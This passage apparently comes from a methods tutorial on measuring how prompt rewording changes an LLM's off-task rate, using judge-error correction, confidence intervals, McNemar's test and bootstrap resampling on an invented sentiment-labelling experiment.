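Even when the judge can't see the prompt's wording, its error rates may differ between paraphrases because the responses may differ. A paraphrase that contains the word "feels" may produce more answers like "The reviewer feels negative about the kettle", a positive-or-negative label that a judge could easily mistake for a description of an emotion. Paraphrases can also change which mistakes the model makes. A judge will probably notice a poem more reliably than a correction that has turned into a light rewrite, so its sensitivity depends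 on which is more common.

Researchers therefore have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each wording from human labels of responses like those in the experiment. Testing the judge on obvious examples they wrote themselves would probably make it look more accurate than it is.

### Uncertainty in the correction

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, usually from a few hundred human labels, so a confidence interval computed as if they were exact is too narrow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to choose which responses people should label to shorten it.

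A standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from. If V stands for the variance of each estimate, then:

V(true rate) ≈ [V(observed rate) + (1 − true rate)² × V(specificity) + (true rate)² × V(sensitivity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

For a proportion *p* based on *n* independent responses, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the final variance on each side of the estimate.

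Suppose the 14% in the earlier example was measured on 1,000 responses, the specificity of 0.95 on 200 responses that people labelled on task, and the sensitivity of 0.90 on 100 that they labelled off task.

| Calculation for the paraphrase | Corrected off-task rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact | 10.6% | 8.1% to 13.1% |
| Including their uncertainty | 10.6% | 6.5% to 14.7% |
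| Including it, with 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 | 10.6% | 7.2% to 13.9% |

Collecting 9,000 more responses would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Having people label 200 more on-task responses would narrow it almost as much and would probably cost far less.

When the true rate is about 10%, sensitivity matters much less than specificity, because the formula multiplies the variance of the sensitivity by about 0.01 and that of the specificity by about 0.8. If a model rarely leaves its task, people's time is therefore best spent on measuring how often the judge flags responses that stayed on task.

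The interval is still calculated as if the human labels were correct. If people disagree about whether "Negative, and rather fed up" is a label or a description of an emotion, the judge's specificity depends on whose labels the researcher uses. She can show how much this matters by repeating the correction with each person's labels.

### Task shifts and random variation

Even with perfect labels, a researcher needs to run the original wording again to see how much the labels change by chance. If the second run uses new responses and new judge labels, it captures random variation from both the model and the judge.

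In an invented experiment, a model responds to the same 1,000 reviews in three runs. The first two runs use the prompt "Label this review positive or negative", and the third uses "Say whether the reviewer feels positive or negative". We assume for now that all the labels are right. The table compares each later run with the first one, review by review.

| Later run | On task both times | On task, then off | Off task, then on | Off task both times |
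|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording again | 957 | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| Reworded | 914 | 55 | 12 | 19 |

Repeating the original wording changed the label for 22 reviews, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the off-task rate rose by only 0.2 points. With the rewording, 67 labels changed and the rate rose by 4.3 points, from 3.1% to 7.4%. Some of those 67 changes would have happened without the rewording, so it would be an overestimate to report that rewording changed the task on 6.7% of reviews.

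Comparing the same reviews makes the estimate more precise, because a review that is confusing under both wordings doesn't affect the difference. If the two wordings had the same off-task rate, the labels that changed would be about equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test calculates the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 55 changes one way and 12 the other, this probability is less than one in a million. For 12 and 10, it is high, so the repeated run shows no sign of a shift.

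The 95% interval for the rise of 4.3 points runs from about 2.7 to 5.9. If the researcher treated the two runs as coming from unrelated reviews, the interval would run from about 2.4 to 6.2. Pairing the runs by review narrows the interval only modestly here because most off-task responses occurred under only one wording.

When the analysis also involves corrections or several responses per review, resampling is easier than deriving a formula:

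1. Draw 1,000 reviews at random from the original 1,000, allowing the same review to come up more than once.
2. For each review drawn, keep all its responses to every wording together.
3. Draw a new set of human-labelled responses in the same way and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each wording.
4. Recalculate the corrected off-task rates and the difference between them.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

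A review's responses should stay together because they aren't independent. Reviews of the same product aren't independent either, so if the data contain many of them, the researcher should draw whole products instead of single reviews. In *JudgeSense*, for example, 250 relevance items came from 50 topics, so they carried less information than 250 unrelated items would have.

Models from the same company aren't independent evidence either. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judge models by the eight companies that trained them, one of which trained seven. Ignoring these groups would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. After accounting for the groups, they could establish that rewording lowered agreement by more than 2 points for only two of their four kinds of judgment.

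The steps above test one rewording. To make a claim about rewording in general, the researcher needs several paraphrases and has to resample those as well. If five paraphrases raise the off-task rate by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 points, the average rise is 4 points, but most of it comes from the last paraphrase. Given how much the five results vary, a 95% interval for the average effect of other such paraphrases runs from about −2 to 10 points, and more reviews would barely narrow it. The fifth paraphrase clearly has an effect, but five paraphrases are too few to show that rewording usually does.

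### Requested task against performed task

The Rogan–Gladen correction handles two labels, such as on task and off task. To learn which other tasks the model performed, a researcher needs a method for several labels. If people can read a random sample of the responses from each wording, she can estimate which tasks the model actually performed in the responses the judge gave each label.

In the invented experiment, people read every judge-flagged response to the rewording and a random half of the rest. They didn't see the judge's labels or the wording.

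| Judge's label | Responses | Read by people | Really labelling | Really naming an emotion | Really summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 860 | 430 | 426 | 2 | 2 |
| Naming an emotion | 90 | 90 | 52 | 38 | 0 |
| Summarising | 50 | 50 | 22 | 0 | 28 |

People read only half of the responses that the first row represents, so its last three figures must be doubled to 852, 4 and 4. The column totals are then 926 responses that labelled the review, 42 that named an emotion and 32 that summarised it. The judge flagged 14% of the responses as off task, but only 7.4% were. Most of its false alarms were responses such as "The reviewer feels negative", which it misclassified as descriptions of an emotion.

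Applying the same procedure to the first run of the original wording lowers its estimated off-task rate from 6.0% to 3.1%. The rewording therefore raised the rate by 4.3 points, rather than the 8 points calculated from the judge's labels. Allowing for the responses that nobody read widens the interval for this rise slightly, to between about 2.5 and 6.1 points.

The judge's specificity was 96.2% for the original wording and 92.0% for the rewording, and its sensitivity also differed. Estimating its error rates using human labels from the original wording alone would have given the rewording an off-task rate of 14.5%, almost twice the correct figure.

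In the final table, each row is a requested task and each of the last three columns is a performed task. Brackets give approximate 95% intervals, which account for both the limited number of reviews and the responses that nobody read.

| Requested task and wording | On-task rate according to the judge | Performed: labelling | Performed: naming an emotion | Performed: summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
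| Labelling, original wording, first run | 94.0% | 96.9% (95.7–98.1) | 1.2% (0.4–2.0) | 1.9% (1.0–2.8) |
| Labelling, original wording, second run | 93.8% | 96.7% (95.5–97.9) | 1.3% (0.5–2.1) | 2.0% (1.0–3.0) |
| Labelling, reworded | 86.0% | 92.6% (90.9–94.3) | 4.2% (2.9–5.5) | 3.2% (2.0–4.4) |
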